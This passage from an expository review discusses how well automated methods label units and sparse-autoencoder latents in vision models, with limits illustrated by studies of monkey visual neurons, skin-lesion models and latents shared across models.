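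The ranking warrants caution because Oikarinen and Weng, who took part in the study, had devised the top two methods, and because the winning version of Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's ratings, which the study also used as a prior. With a fixed prior instead, Linear Explanations still came first in both networks, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty. The study tested only units in late layers. Agents such as MAIA may do better on SAE latents, which are more often monosemantic, so the images that activate a latent most strongly are more representative of the others that activate it.

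### Where words fall short

A label with a single concept can't fully describe a polysemantic unit. For a unit that responds to both snow and dogs, the label "snow" would do well in a generation test, since pictures of snow excite the unit. Adding concepts helps. In an automatic comparison on a ResNet50, one version of Linear Explanations scored a correlation of 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with about four. But a list of four weighted concepts is harder to understand, and it may describe a mixture that an SAE could have separated.

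Labels for texture and geometry have a different problem, in that they can be correct but too vague. For example, "diagonal stripes" does not specify the angle, spacing or contrast.

*Letting the neural code speak* tested machine-written descriptions of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. A language model described each neuron from captions of the images that produced its most extreme responses, and a generator made new pictures from the description. A network then predicted the neuron's response to those pictures. For 96.1% of neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, the best picture's predicted response was above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images reached that level for 8.8% of neurons.

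Only the best picture had to succeed, and the researchers could rotate, shift and resize it, because the descriptions often didn't specify a feature's position or angle. The result therefore shows that the descriptions contain much of what excites a neuron, but not that they are complete. In V1, an early stage that responds to edges and fine patterns, pictures made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for only 57% of neurons, compared with 98% in V4. Words may be too imprecise to describe edges and fine patterns, or the image generator may be unable to draw them accurately.

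In specialised fields, the tools are less reliable. When Bouanani and colleagues labelled latents of a model for skin lesions, their usual VLMs gave generic, non-medical answers, and they had no generator that could produce suitable test images. Several methods labelled one latent "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken, while the contrastive method found "longitudinal nail streaks". But the active and inactive images were so similar that full subtraction also removed useful information, and the method did best at half strength. Crowd workers can't easily check such labels either, because they would need to recognise the streaks.

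Even in a model that links images and words, a latent can have a different meaning for each. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names latents after the words that activate them most. Its "British" latent responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities.

When several models share a latent, a label based on its top images may fit one model but not another. Suppose the latent activates on 100 photographs in SigLIP, 95 of which show dogs, and on 200 in DINOv2, 95 of which show dogs and the rest other furry animals. If the dogs activate it most strongly in both models, the top images in both will show dogs, and "dog" will seem right for both. But "dog" describes 95% of the active images in SigLIP and less than half in DINOv2. "Furry animal" would suit DINOv2 but be too broad for SigLIP.

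Measuring both kinds of error for each model would reveal the difference. It might also show that no single label is accurate for both models, even though the latent has the same index number in each.
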